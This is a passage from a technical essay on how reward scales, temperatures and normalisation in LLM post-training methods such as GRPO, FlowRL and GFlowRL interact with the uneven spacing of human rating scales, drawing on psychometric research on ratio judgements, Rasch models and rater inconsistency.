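If only two ratings occur, s and a higher one t, the softmax policy depends on a single gap. An increasing recoding changes this gap from t − s to f(t) − f(s), and the temperature

τ′ = τ · (f(t) − f(s))/(t − s)

restores the odds exactly. A checker could score right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, or 100 and −7, and the second scheme would merely need 107 times the temperature. (The power rule has the same freedom if both ratings are positive before and after the recoding. With scores of 1 and 0, every positive exponent gives the same policy.)

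Pass-or-fail rewards therefore never reveal whether a rating scale has equal steps. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show how much a temperature can absorb in this case. They study training that gives a model credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which favours hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and it rises with p at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). In ordinary training the rate is 1. They prove that the best policy under the new objective, with the usual KL penalty, is the softmax policy with temperature

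τ/(k(1 − p)^(k−1)),

where p is that policy's own success rate. With four attempts, the temperature is about a third of τ for a problem that the trained model solves 10% of the time, and 250 times τ for one that it solves 90% of the time. So a quite different goal amounts to choosing a different temperature for each prompt.

Matrenok and colleagues also show that this equivalence fails for graded scores when the goal is a high score for the best of k attempts. Suppose k is 2 and the trained policy produces ratings of 1, 3 and 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Improving one attempt from 1 to 3 raises the better score by the full two points only if the other attempt got a 1, which has probability 0.2. Improving it from 3 to 5 does so if the other attempt got a 1 or a 3, which has probability 0.5. The upper step therefore counts 2.5 times as much as the lower one, though both are two points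 on the rating form. Changing the temperature scales both steps equally, so no single temperature can reproduce this difference.

The same reasoning gives a test for any three ratings s₁ < s₂ < s₃. A new temperature can absorb an increasing recoding exactly when

(f(s₃) − f(s₂))/(f(s₂) − f(s₁)) = (s₃ − s₂)/(s₂ − s₁).

The temperature that corrects one step also corrects the other if and only if the ratio of the two steps stays the same.

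Squaring the ratings 1, 3 and 5 fails the test because the steps between them change from 2 and 2 to 8 and 16. If the original temperature was 1, setting τ = 8 preserves the odds between the top two answers, since 16/8 = 2. But it shrinks the step between the bottom two from 2 to 8/8 = 1 and raises the lowest answer's probability from 0.016 to 0.042. Setting τ = 4 restores the lower step to 2, but it doubles the upper step to 4 and reduces the lowest answer's probability to 0.002.

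A five-point scale has four steps between neighbouring ratings. Choosing τ can fix the size of one step, but we need evidence about the raters to determine the sizes of the other three relative to it.

### From the power rule to softmax

The power rule can imitate the softmax policy if the designer adjusts an offset as well as the exponent. Add b to every rating and use the exponent b/τ. Dividing every weight by the constant b^(b/τ) doesn't change the policy, so the weights are

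(1 + s/b)^(b/τ).

The logarithm of this weight is

(b/τ) · log(1 + s/b) = s/τ − s²/(2bτ) + …,

where every term after the first shrinks to nothing as b grows. The weight therefore tends to exp(s/τ). For ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and τ = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Offset and exponent b | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.186 | 0.779 |
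| 100 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.857 |
| Softmax | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |

A large offset alone would pull the policy towards the reference policy, but the large exponent counteracts this. The two rules are therefore more similar than their formulas suggest. A team that tunes the offset and the exponent on a set of test prompts could end up with a rule very close to softmax.

Adjusting two parameters can also hide a recoding that would be visible with only one. Suppose the ratings 1, 3 and 5 are squared to give 1, 9 and 25. Adding 7 gives 8, 16 and 32, each twice the one before. With an exponent of 2/log 2, or about 2.89, each doubling multiplies the weight by e², which is exactly the original softmax policy at τ = 1. A fourth rating of 7 would reveal the recoding, because squaring it and adding 7 gives 56, which is only 1.75 times 32.

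### Ways of choosing the temperature

Designers can fix τ, tie it to the spread of the ratings, set it by a limit on the KL divergence, or try several values and keep the one that works best. The first three rules respond differently when someone squares the ratings 1, 3 and 5 without telling the designer. In the next table, each rule gave τ = 1 before the squaring, and p0 is uniform.

| What stays fixed | New τ | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 |
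|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before squaring) | 1 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| τ itself | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| τ divided by the standard deviation | 6.11 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.915 |
| KL divergence from p0 | 7.12 | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.877 |

The second and third rules prevent the collapse onto the top answer, because most of the change in the policy came from the larger numbers. Neither rule restores the original policy, because each still has only one temperature to adjust.

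Dividing by the standard deviation works because recoding each rating s as a·s + b multiplies the standard deviation by a, so the standardised ratings stay the same. The training algorithm GRPO does this within each group of answers that the model gives to a prompt. In a group of two, the mean lies halfway between the ratings and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the higher-rated answer always gets +1 and the lower-rated one −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference is left. Any increasing recoding then leaves the standardised ratings unchanged, as someone who trusts only the order of the ratings would want. In larger groups, the standardised ratings also depend on the spacing between the original ratings.

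For pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the standardised gap between right and wrong is

1/√(p(1 − p)).

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, uses this to analyse GRPO over repeated rounds of training, leaving out the clipping step. The success rate is that of the latest model, so the temperature changes as the model improves. Suppose τ = 1 in standardised units and the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the first round's target is a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.4 in the original units, which succeeds 75% of the time. At that success rate the standard deviation is 0.43, and the next target succeeds only 72% of the time. Over further rounds, the success rate settles at 68%. Mroueh proves that the final rate is always higher than the reference policy's, but in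 this example fixing the temperature at 0.4 would have kept it at 75%.

A KL budget is a limit ε on how far the policy may move. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, apply one to robots that pursue several goals at once. They find each goal's temperature by minimising

g(τ) = τε + τ · average of log Σ p0(y) exp(s(y)/τ),

where the average runs over situations and p0 is the policy from the previous round. The slope of g is ε minus the average KL divergence, so at the minimum the policy spends exactly the budget. If someone multiplies all the ratings by a, then g(aτ) becomes a times the old g(τ), so the best temperature is also a times larger. Adding a constant to the ratings adds the same constant to g and leaves the best temperature alone.

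One test used an agent with three possible actions and two goals. When each goal had its own KL budget, multiplying the first goal's rewards by 20 did not change the policy. With an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards, the policy shifted to the best action for the first goal, even when the weights favoured the second. In a simulated running task, making the penalty for energy use ten times larger stopped the weighted-sum method from finding policies that ran well, but the method with KL budgets still found them. These rewards were in different physical units, and nobody could have known in advance how they should compare.

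Tuning the temperature on an outcome also corrects for a change of unit, if the search covers a wide enough range and the outcome doesn't depend on the numbers used for the ratings. For example, a team might try five temperatures and keep the one whose answers bring users back most often. If the team then doubles its ratings, the best temperature doubles too. But tuning only finds the best softmax policy for the existing numbers, and that policy may not be very good if the steps between ratings are uneven.

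### Units that differ between prompts

All of this assumes that one recoding applies everywhere. If different people rate the answers to different prompts, each prompt x may have its own recoding a_x·s + b_x. The softmax weight is then

exp(b_x/τ) · exp(a_x·s/τ).

Normalising removes the first factor, so each prompt can have its own shift, as shown earlier. The second factor gives the prompt an effective temperature of τ/a_x, so a single τ cannot suit both a rater who uses the full rating scale and one who stays near the middle.

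Averaging a KL budget over prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose two prompts have different raters, and each prompt has a better and a worse answer that are equally likely under the reference policy. The average budget is 0.22. If both raters put the answers two points apart, the policy gives each better answer 82% of the time. If the second rater has the same opinion but expresses it as a one-point gap, the shares become 88% and 73%. The average KL is still 0.22, but the policy moves further from the reference on the prompt whose rater used the wider gap. In the formula for g, a separate shift for each prompt only adds the average shift, whereas separate multipliers don't factor out of the average.

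The same distinction applies to standard deviations. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation with dividing by one global standard deviation. Only the first sets a separate unit for each prompt. The next table shows which changes of scale leave each rule's result unchanged, assuming the global standard deviation measures spread around each prompt's own mean.

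| How τ is set | Separate shifts | One new unit for all prompts | Separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | yes | no | no |
| Global standard deviation | yes | yes | no |
| Average KL budget | yes | yes | no |
| One τ tuned on an outcome | yes | yes | no |
| Standard deviation of each prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| KL budget for each prompt | yes | yes | yes |

The methods in the last two rows can magnify noise. Ratings of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 have the same standardised values as ratings of 1, 3 and 5, so a policy that standardises each prompt separately treats them identically. If the first rater really found the three answers much alike, standardising exaggerates the differences between them. A separate KL budget for each prompt does the same, and sometimes no temperature can use all of it. If the reference policy already gives top-rated answers 90% of the time, even lowering the temperature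 until the policy gives only those answers produces a divergence of just −log 0.9, or about 0.11.

When rewards are pass-or-fail, standardising them within each prompt also lowers the temperature on very easy and very hard problems, which gives those problems extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a weight of about 4.6 for a problem the model solves 5% or 95% of the time, compared with 2 for one it solves half the time. Training for success in at least one of several attempts also adjusts the temperature prompt by prompt, but it raises the temperature on easy problems and so gives them less weight.

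### FlowRL and GFlowRL

FlowRL and GFlowRL, the two systems for training reasoning models described earlier, target a softmax policy and combine several of these choices. In FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues standardise the rewards within each group of eight attempts at a problem before multiplying them by 15, so the softmax temperature is 1/15 of a standard deviation.

If four of the eight attempts succeed, right and wrong answers are 2 units apart after standardising. If only one succeeds, the gap is 1/√(⅛ × ⅞), or about 3.02. Multiplying these gaps by 15 gives log-odds of 30 and about 45. The target can also change between groups for the same problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, about 6% of groups of eight will have exactly one success or one failure, and the gap in those groups is 3.02 instead of the usual 2 or so.

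GFlowRL's formulas use the reward without standardising it, and Liu and colleagues set the multiplier to 8 by default. With rewards of 0 and 1, this gives a gap of 8 in log-odds, compared with at least 30 in FlowRL. The two multipliers have different units, so they can't be compared directly, even though one number is about twice the other.

Both systems also divide log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because the log-probability of a long answer is a sum over thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) and can make training unstable. This has a large effect on the temperature. Write β for the multiplier, r for the reward that it multiplies, L for the number of tokens, and c for a constant that the program sets for each prompt. The training error is zero when

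(1/L) · log(π(y)/p0(y)) = βr(y) − c.

Multiplying by L gives

π(y) = p0(y) · exp(Lβr(y)) · exp(−Lc).

If all the answers have the same length, the last factor is a constant and the policy is a softmax policy with τ = 1/(Lβ). Liu and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix. For answers of 1,000 tokens, FlowRL's log-odds of 30 become 30,000, so wrong answers have essentially no probability under the target. The correct answers all have the same reward, so they keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, and any variety in the target comes from those.

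If the lengths differ, the factor exp(−Lc) differs too. Liu and colleagues call the resulting distortion mild, because lengths vary only modestly within a group in their reasoning tasks. Its size also depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose half of the right answers, by probability under the reference policy, have 1,000 tokens and half have 1,500, and wrong answers have a negligible share of the target. Since βr − c is the same number d for every right answer, the long ones gain a factor of exp(500d) over the short ones. If the reference policy is right half the time, the probabilities sum to one when

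0.25 · exp(1,000d) + 0.25 · exp(1,500d) = 1,

which makes exp(500d) about 1.3. If it is right only 1% of the time, both coefficients are 0.005 and the factor is about 5.5. So on hard problems the target can strongly favour long answers that are no more correct than short ones.

These are properties of the target, which a few hundred training steps may not come close to reaching. The tests of the multiplier fit this picture. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters using four values, and measured its accuracy on six sets of maths problems:

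| Multiplier | Average of six sets | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.3% | 58.9% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 64.3% | 59.5% |
| 15 | 35.6% | 67.0% | 54.5% |
| 30 | 35.1% | 69.0% | 50.6% |

They chose a multiplier of 15 because it had the best average. Someone who cared only about MATH-500 would have chosen 30, or 10 if they cared only about AMC 2023, so tuning the multiplier still requires choosing which result to optimise. In GFlowRL, Liu and colleagues tried multipliers of 1, 5, 8, 10 and 15, and the average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the target already favours a right answer by log-odds of 1,000 when the multiplier is 1, so raising the multiplier can't make much difference to the target. Its effect on accuracy probably comes from the size of the training updates.

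FlowRL uses a small neural network to learn the constant c for each prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned constant. A wrong constant acts like a shift in all the rewards for a prompt, which doesn't change the softmax policy. Its average effect on training is also zero if the answers come from the current policy and have equal lengths, because probabilities that sum to one can't all rise together. A wrong constant still adds noise, and Liu and colleagues reached 40.9% with a method that estimates the constant from the group of answers and limits the influence of extreme ones.

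None of these experiments shows how either system would treat a five-point human rating. Suppose one prompt's answers were all 1,000 tokens long and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1. FlowRL's target would then favour a 5 over a 4 by log-odds of 15,000, so it would sample only top-rated answers, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. Uneven steps on the rating form would no longer affect sampling, but a 4 would also be treated the same as a 1.

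## What tests of human ratings show about their scale

Only evidence about raters can show whether the steps on a rating form are equal and whether its zero means none of the quality being rated. Psychologists began collecting this evidence long before language models existed, mostly by asking people to judge sounds and weights. More recent studies test survey answers and ratings of text.

### Ratios and differences

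Suppose people judge the same pairs of sounds twice, once by saying how many times as loud the second sound is and once by saying how far apart the two are. If they can do both, their answers should fit together as ratios and differences of one set of numbers. The psychologist Torgerson reported in 1961 that they don't (quoted at length in Narens 1997, *On Subjective Intensity and Its Measurement*). He plotted the logarithm of the scale built from ratio judgements against the scale built from difference judgements, and the points usually fell close to a straight line. Things separated by equal differences therefore also had roughly equal ratios, which can't hold for a single set of numbers. For example, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal, but the ratios are 2 and 1.5. Torgerson concluded that a person "perceives or appreciates but a single quantitative relation" between two things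 and reports it in whatever form the experimenter asks for.

An experiment can test whether people judge both ratios and differences only if it varies both members of each pair. If listeners compare every sound with the same standard, ratios and differences always rise together. When both members vary, ratios and differences can rank the pairs differently. For example, 4/1 is larger than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is smaller than 7 − 3. Someone who judged ratios on one task and differences on the other would put these two pairs in opposite orders.

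Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, reanalysed nine experiments of this kind, on loudness, pitch, heaviness, darkness, the positions of American cities and the likableness of adjectives. The two tasks gave nearly the same order in all nine. Birnbaum's theory, that people judge the same relation in both tasks, fitted every data set better than a rival theory in which people judge both ratios and differences but exaggerate the ratios, so that "seven times" stands for a felt ratio of about 3.8. When Birnbaum allowed for much stronger exaggeration, so that "eight times" stood for a felt ratio of 2, the rival fitted better in one experiment, the one on adjectives. This exception matters because judging how likable a word is resembles judging an answer more than lifting a weight does. But the stated ratios in that experiment still can't be taken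 at face value, since they are exaggerated even under the rival theory.

In the experiments on cities, people answered questions such as how many times as far east Philadelphia is as San Francisco, which have no true answer because no place has zero easterliness. Birnbaum proposes that they judged a distance on a mental map and matched it to the examples in the instructions. The largest distance eastward became "eight times", no distance became "equal", and the same distance westward became "one eighth". Equal distances then receive equal ratios, and the answers fit a ratio model well. They would also pass an obvious consistency check, that "twice" followed by "three times" should make "six times", because exp(d₁) · exp(d₂) = exp(d₁ + d₂). Consistent ratios are therefore not enough to show that people judge ratios.

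Hardin and Birnbaum (1990), in *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, tested this explanation by changing the examples. They asked 50 students to compare the prestige of occupations. The largest example in the instructions was "four times" for 26 students and "sixty-four times" for the other 24, though all could use any number. The median judgment was that a physician had 4 times the prestige of a trash collector in the first group and 64 times in the second.

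The median judgements in the second group were roughly the cubes of those in the first. A reward-proportional policy has a fixed exponent, so cubing the ratings changes its sampling probabilities. If raters of answers behave in the same way, the examples on the instruction sheet would determine how strongly the policy prefers one answer to another.

### Number words and numbers

Narens calls the habit of representing "three times as intense" as multiplication by 3 "strange, unfounded, and non-rigorous". The alternative is to let people's behaviour determine the multiplier. Suppose a listener who is asked to make a tone p times as loud multiplies its loudness by some factor f(p). Being asked to double the loudness and to triple it, in either order, then leads the listener to multiply it by f(2) · f(3). Narens turned this into a testable condition, commutativity, which requires that the order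 of the two steps not matter. A second condition, multiplicativity, requires that doubling and then tripling give the same result as "six times", or f(2) · f(3) = f(6). Unless both conditions hold, the numbers people name can't be read as numbers.

Experimenters at the University of Regensburg tested both conditions with ten listeners, who turned a tone up until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as another. Each listener made every adjustment 15 times, and nearly all the listeners worked from two starting levels. The order of doubling and tripling made no reliable difference in 17 of 19 tests. But in 16 of those 17, doubling and tripling in succession gave a different result from a single "six times" adjustment. For most listeners, the tone reached by doubling and tripling was louder than their "six times" tone, by about 5 decibels on average, and even louder than their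 "seven times" tone.

No power function can correct this failure, because if f(p) were p^β, then f(2) · f(3) would be 6^β, which is f(6), and the second condition would hold. The listeners' number words must therefore be corrected in some other way before they can serve as weights. Meeting the first condition also doesn't show that the listeners judged ratios, because a listener who added one fixed amount for "twice" and another for "three times" would get the same result in either order.

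### Ratings and magnitude estimates

When people rate sounds from 1 to 7 and also give them numbers in proportion to their loudness (magnitude estimates), the ratings plotted against the estimates form a curve. *On scales of sensation* (Marks, 1974) collected results from dozens of loudness experiments. In most of them, judged loudness was close to a power of the sound pressure. The median exponent was 0.54 for methods that ask about ratios and 0.27 for methods that ask about intervals, including category ratings. Interval-method values are therefore roughly the square roots of ratio-method values, so sounds with magnitude estimates of 1, 4, 9 and 16 would be about equally spaced on the rating scale.

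Marks argues that both scales are valid, and that one measures the strength of a sensation while the other measures how different two sensations are. A person who gives three sounds the numbers 1, 2 and 3 may also say that the second sounds more like the third than like the first. If Marks is right, a designer has to decide which scale a policy should follow. Birnbaum replies that people have only one scale, and that the curve comes from how they turn differences into numbers. The prestige experiment supports Birnbaum, because changing only the examples changed the ratios.

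Category ratings also depend on the other items being rated. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) asked people how dark dot patterns looked. The spacing of darkness levels in the set affected category ratings and magnitude estimates in a similar way. A rater who sees mostly poor answers may likewise use the grades differently from one who sees mostly good answers.

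### How uneven the steps are

Economists have argued about equal steps because they often average people's ratings of their own happiness. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Bond and Lang showed in 2019 that some increasing recoding of the answers could reverse virtually every finding based on such scales. The earlier example of ten raters shows how. A got nine 4s and a 3, while B got six 5s and four 1s, so A leads by 3.9 to 3.4. More raters place A above each of the three lower steps, but more place B above the top one. Multiplying each step by the difference in these shares and adding up gives A's lead:

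0.4 · (step 1 to 2) + 0.4 · (step 2 to 3) + 0.3 · (step 3 to 4) − 0.6 · (step 4 to 5).

A leads B by 0.5 if every step is worth one point, but B leads by 0.1 if the top step is worth two. If A had the larger share of ratings above every step, no increasing recoding could reverse its lead.

Whether such reversals matter in practice depends on how people space the grades. In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven numbers had seemed. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of unevenness, C, is the standard deviation of the steps between neighbouring numbers, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single step covers the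 whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks on attention and understanding, the average C was 0.174. Three other methods gave similar results. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but its effect on a sampling policy is larger than that suggests. On a scale with K grades, the standard deviation of the steps is C · √(K − 2) times the average step. With eleven grades and C = 0.174 that is 0.52, so a typical step is about 50% larger or smaller than the average. Sliders set at random would have given an average C of about 0.3. If C were also 0.174 on a five-point form, two steps might be worth 1.3 points each and the other two 0.7. At τ = 1, a softmax policy using these step sizes would multiply the odds by 3.7 for a large step and 2.0 for a small one, instead of 2.7 for each.

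It could also change which answer leads. In the example, A's lead disappears when the top step is worth about 1.5 points and the others between 0.8 and 0.9. That spacing has a C of 0.17, almost exactly the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured. But most raters would have to stretch the same step for the lead to change, and the irregularities in the slider data mostly differed from rater to rater. Averaging over many raters should smooth some of them out.

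Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated about 28,000 published estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of the results, far fewer than "virtually all", some increasing recoding of the ratings could reverse the direction. Recodings as uneven as people's real scale use could reverse about 25%. The relative sizes of effects were more fragile. For example, the income needed to make up for being unemployed varied substantially even under plausible recodings. A softmax policy depends on the relative sizes of effects as well as their directions.

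### Rasch models

A Rasch model estimates the steps from the grades themselves, without asking raters how they see the scale. Let q be the quality of an answer, h the harshness of a rater, and c_k the threshold between grade k − 1 and grade k. The model is

log(P(grade k)/P(grade k − 1)) = q − h − c_k.

A logit is the logarithm of the odds, and q, h and c_k are all in logits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fit this model, with an extra term for the difficulty of each question, to ratings of online comments. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a similar equation for summaries that people and language models rated from 1 to 5.

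To see what the model does to grades, take a rater with h = 0 and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For an answer with q = 0, the odds of a 2 over a 1 are e^1.5, those of a 3 over a 2 are e^0.5, and so on up the form. The five grades then have probabilities of about 5%, 24%, 40%, 24% and 5%, and the average grade is 3. The same calculation for better answers gives:

| Quality in logits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
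|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.00 | 3.87 | 4.48 | 4.79 | 4.92 |

Equal improvements in quality raise the average grade less and less as answers get better, because the form has nothing above a 5. A revision that makes every answer one logit better raises the average grade by 0.87 for a middling answer and by 0.13 for an excellent one. Someone who treats the grades as equal steps would wrongly conclude that the revision hardly helps excellent answers. At τ = 1, a softmax policy based on average grades multiplies the odds by 2.4 for the middling answer's improvement and by 1.1 for the excellent answer's, while a policy based on the logits multiplies them by 2.7 in both cases.

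A harsher rater doesn't lower all grades equally. A rater who is one logit harsher lowers the average grade of the answer with q = 2 by 0.61, from 4.48 to 3.87, but lowers that of the answer with q = 0 by 0.87. Subtracting each rater's average grade would therefore not completely remove the difference between the two raters.

The model puts all raters on one scale because harshness and thresholds cancel when one rater grades two answers. Suppose the grades are k and k − 1. The odds that the first answer got the higher one are

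exp(q₁ − h − c_k)/exp(q₂ − h − c_k) = exp(q₁ − q₂).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the logits have an arbitrary zero but a fixed unit, like rewards learned from choices. The formula also gives a way to test the model. If the first answer beats the second by 3 to 1 among raters who gave one a 1 and the other a 2, it should also win by 3 to 1 among raters who gave one a 4 and the other a 5. If it doesn't, the logits, like the grades, are not an interval scale.

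The thresholds show whether raters use every grade. Grade k is more likely than the grade below it when q − h is above c_k, and more likely than the grade above it when q − h is below c_{k+1}. If c_{k+1} is lower than c_k, no answer can satisfy both conditions, so grade k is never the most likely one.

Sachdeva and Boudol worked with 50,070 comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness on ten questions, nine of which had five responses. To get a well-behaved scale from the human ratings, the analysis merged responses on eight questions. Only the questions about sentiment and respect kept all five, and those about violence and genocide kept two. When nine language models rated comments with the original responses, they agreed closely on the violence question, scoring 0.758 on a measure whose maximum is 1, but the thresholds between its responses were out of order. High agreement between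 raters is therefore not evidence that the responses work as ordered steps. People wrote the comments, so a form for rating a model's answers would need its own analysis.

### Repeat ratings of the same answer

Every method so far assumes that a rater has a reasonably steady opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language models' replies. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Among the pairs that differed by at least 15 points, 44 had exactly the same prompt, reply and model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. This average leaves out pairs with smaller differences, so it doesn't show how inconsistent people usually are. One person saw "Hello" answered with an offer of help on three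 occasions, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

Recoding can't remove the differences among the greeting's ratings, because an increasing recoding that made 10, 50 and 100 equal would also make every number between them equal. Sampling in proportion to the score would give the greeting ten times as much weight on the day it was rated 100 as on the day it was rated 10. A softmax policy with τ = 25, which corresponds to τ = 1 on a five-point form, would give it 37 times as much.

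Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about. They thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot in 14 others. One person rated the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model twice, giving it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

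In PluriHarms, a second collection of ratings, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. Averaging many ratings would remove such variation if it were random. However, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and collecting more ratings from both groups would not remove that gap.

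### Pooling several raters

Suppose rater 1 gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while rater 2 gives A a 2 and B a 5. B has the higher mean, 4 to 3. If each rater has their own interval scale, each of rater 1's grades s can be recoded as 4(s − 3) + 1 without losing any information. This turns the 4 into a 5 and the 3 into a 1, and A then has the higher mean, 3.5 to 3.

At τ = 1, a softmax policy would favour B by 2.7 to 1 before the recoding and A by 1.6 to 1 after it. As before, no temperature can reverse which answer is more likely. In general, if rater 1's points are worth a₁ and rater 2's are worth a₂, A leads by (a₁ − 3a₂)/2. The grades don't determine whether one of rater 1's points is worth more than three of rater 2's, so someone has to judge that.

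A geometric mean avoids the problem if the raters differ only in their units. Let rater i's numbers be multiplied by a_i, for n raters who all rate the same answers. The pooled score of an answer becomes

(a₁s₁ · a₂s₂ · … · a_n s_n)^(1/n) = (a₁a₂ … a_n)^(1/n) · (s₁s₂ … s_n)^(1/n).

The first factor is the same for every answer, so it changes neither the order nor the reward-proportional policy. In the example, the geometric means are √8 = 2.83 for A and √15 = 3.87 for B. Doubling rater 1's numbers raises the means to 4.00 and 5.48, so A still has 0.73 times the score of B. But recoding rater 1's numbers as 4(s − 3) + 1 also moves the zero, and the means become √10 = 3.16 and √5 = 2.24, which puts A ahead. A geometric mean is therefore safe only if every rater's scale has a true zero, and the experiments on ratios give little reason to expect that.

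Other ways of pooling make different assumptions. The next table assumes that all the raters have rated the same answers.

| Pooling method | What may differ between raters | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the zero | the size of a point |
| Geometric mean | the unit | a true zero for everyone |
| Mean of standardised ratings | zero and unit | how widely each rater's opinions spread |
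| Median, with an odd number of raters | nothing | the meaning of each grade, though steps may be unequal |
| Mean rank | any increasing recoding | the value of one place in the ranking |
| Rasch model | harshness | thresholds and consistency |

With only two answers, standardising and ranking both leave A and B tied. Ranking is the cautious choice when raters use the form very differently, as the participants in R4's user study did. However, it would give rater 1's slight preference and rater 2's strong one equal weight even if the difference in strength were real.

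None of these methods helps if the raters are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could rate consistently, so repeat ratings wouldn't reveal the disagreement, but interviewing raters about how they read the instructions might.

### Testing a rating task

A designer could slip some answers into the rating queue a second time before relying on differences between ratings. If two ratings of the same answer differ as much as ratings of different answers, the ratings are too noisy for the spacing of the grades to matter much yet.

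The designer could then ask raters to compare improvements, such as whether the step from answer A to answer B is larger than the step from D to E. Birnbaum found that people do seem to judge both ratios and differences when the things they compare are themselves differences, perhaps because a difference has a natural zero. Their answers must also be consistent, so that if A to B is a larger step than D to E, and B to C is a larger step than E to F, then A to C is larger than D to F. If raters violate this rule more often than chance slips would explain, no spacing of the grades can represent their judgements. If they obey it, the same comparisons show whether a step at the bottom of the form is as large as one at the top.

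Asking people to choose between two answers can test whether ratings are equally spaced without asking them to judge the spacing. If the ratings are equally spaced and people's choices are equally noisy at both ends of the scale, an answer rated 5 should beat one rated 4 as often as an answer rated 2 beats one rated 1. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 70% win rate and a 60% one, at the 5% significance level, requires roughly 350 comparisons at each end.

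A Rasch analysis can reveal rating categories that don't work as intended. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applies four criteria to survey responses: at least ten uses of each category, average scores that rise from one category to the next, thresholds in the right order, and errors not much larger than the Rasch model predicts. A form can meet all four and still have unequal steps. For example, thresholds of −3, −2.9, 2 and 2.1 are in the right order but unevenly spaced.

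Finally, the designer could give two groups of raters the same answers but change something that shouldn't matter for one group, such as the examples in the instructions or the quality of the other answers in the batch. The designer would then plot one group's average rating of each answer against the other's. If the points lie on a rising straight line, the change has affected only the zero and the unit of the scale, and adjusting the temperature can compensate for it. If they lie on a curve, the relative sizes of the steps between ratings depend on how the designer set up the task.
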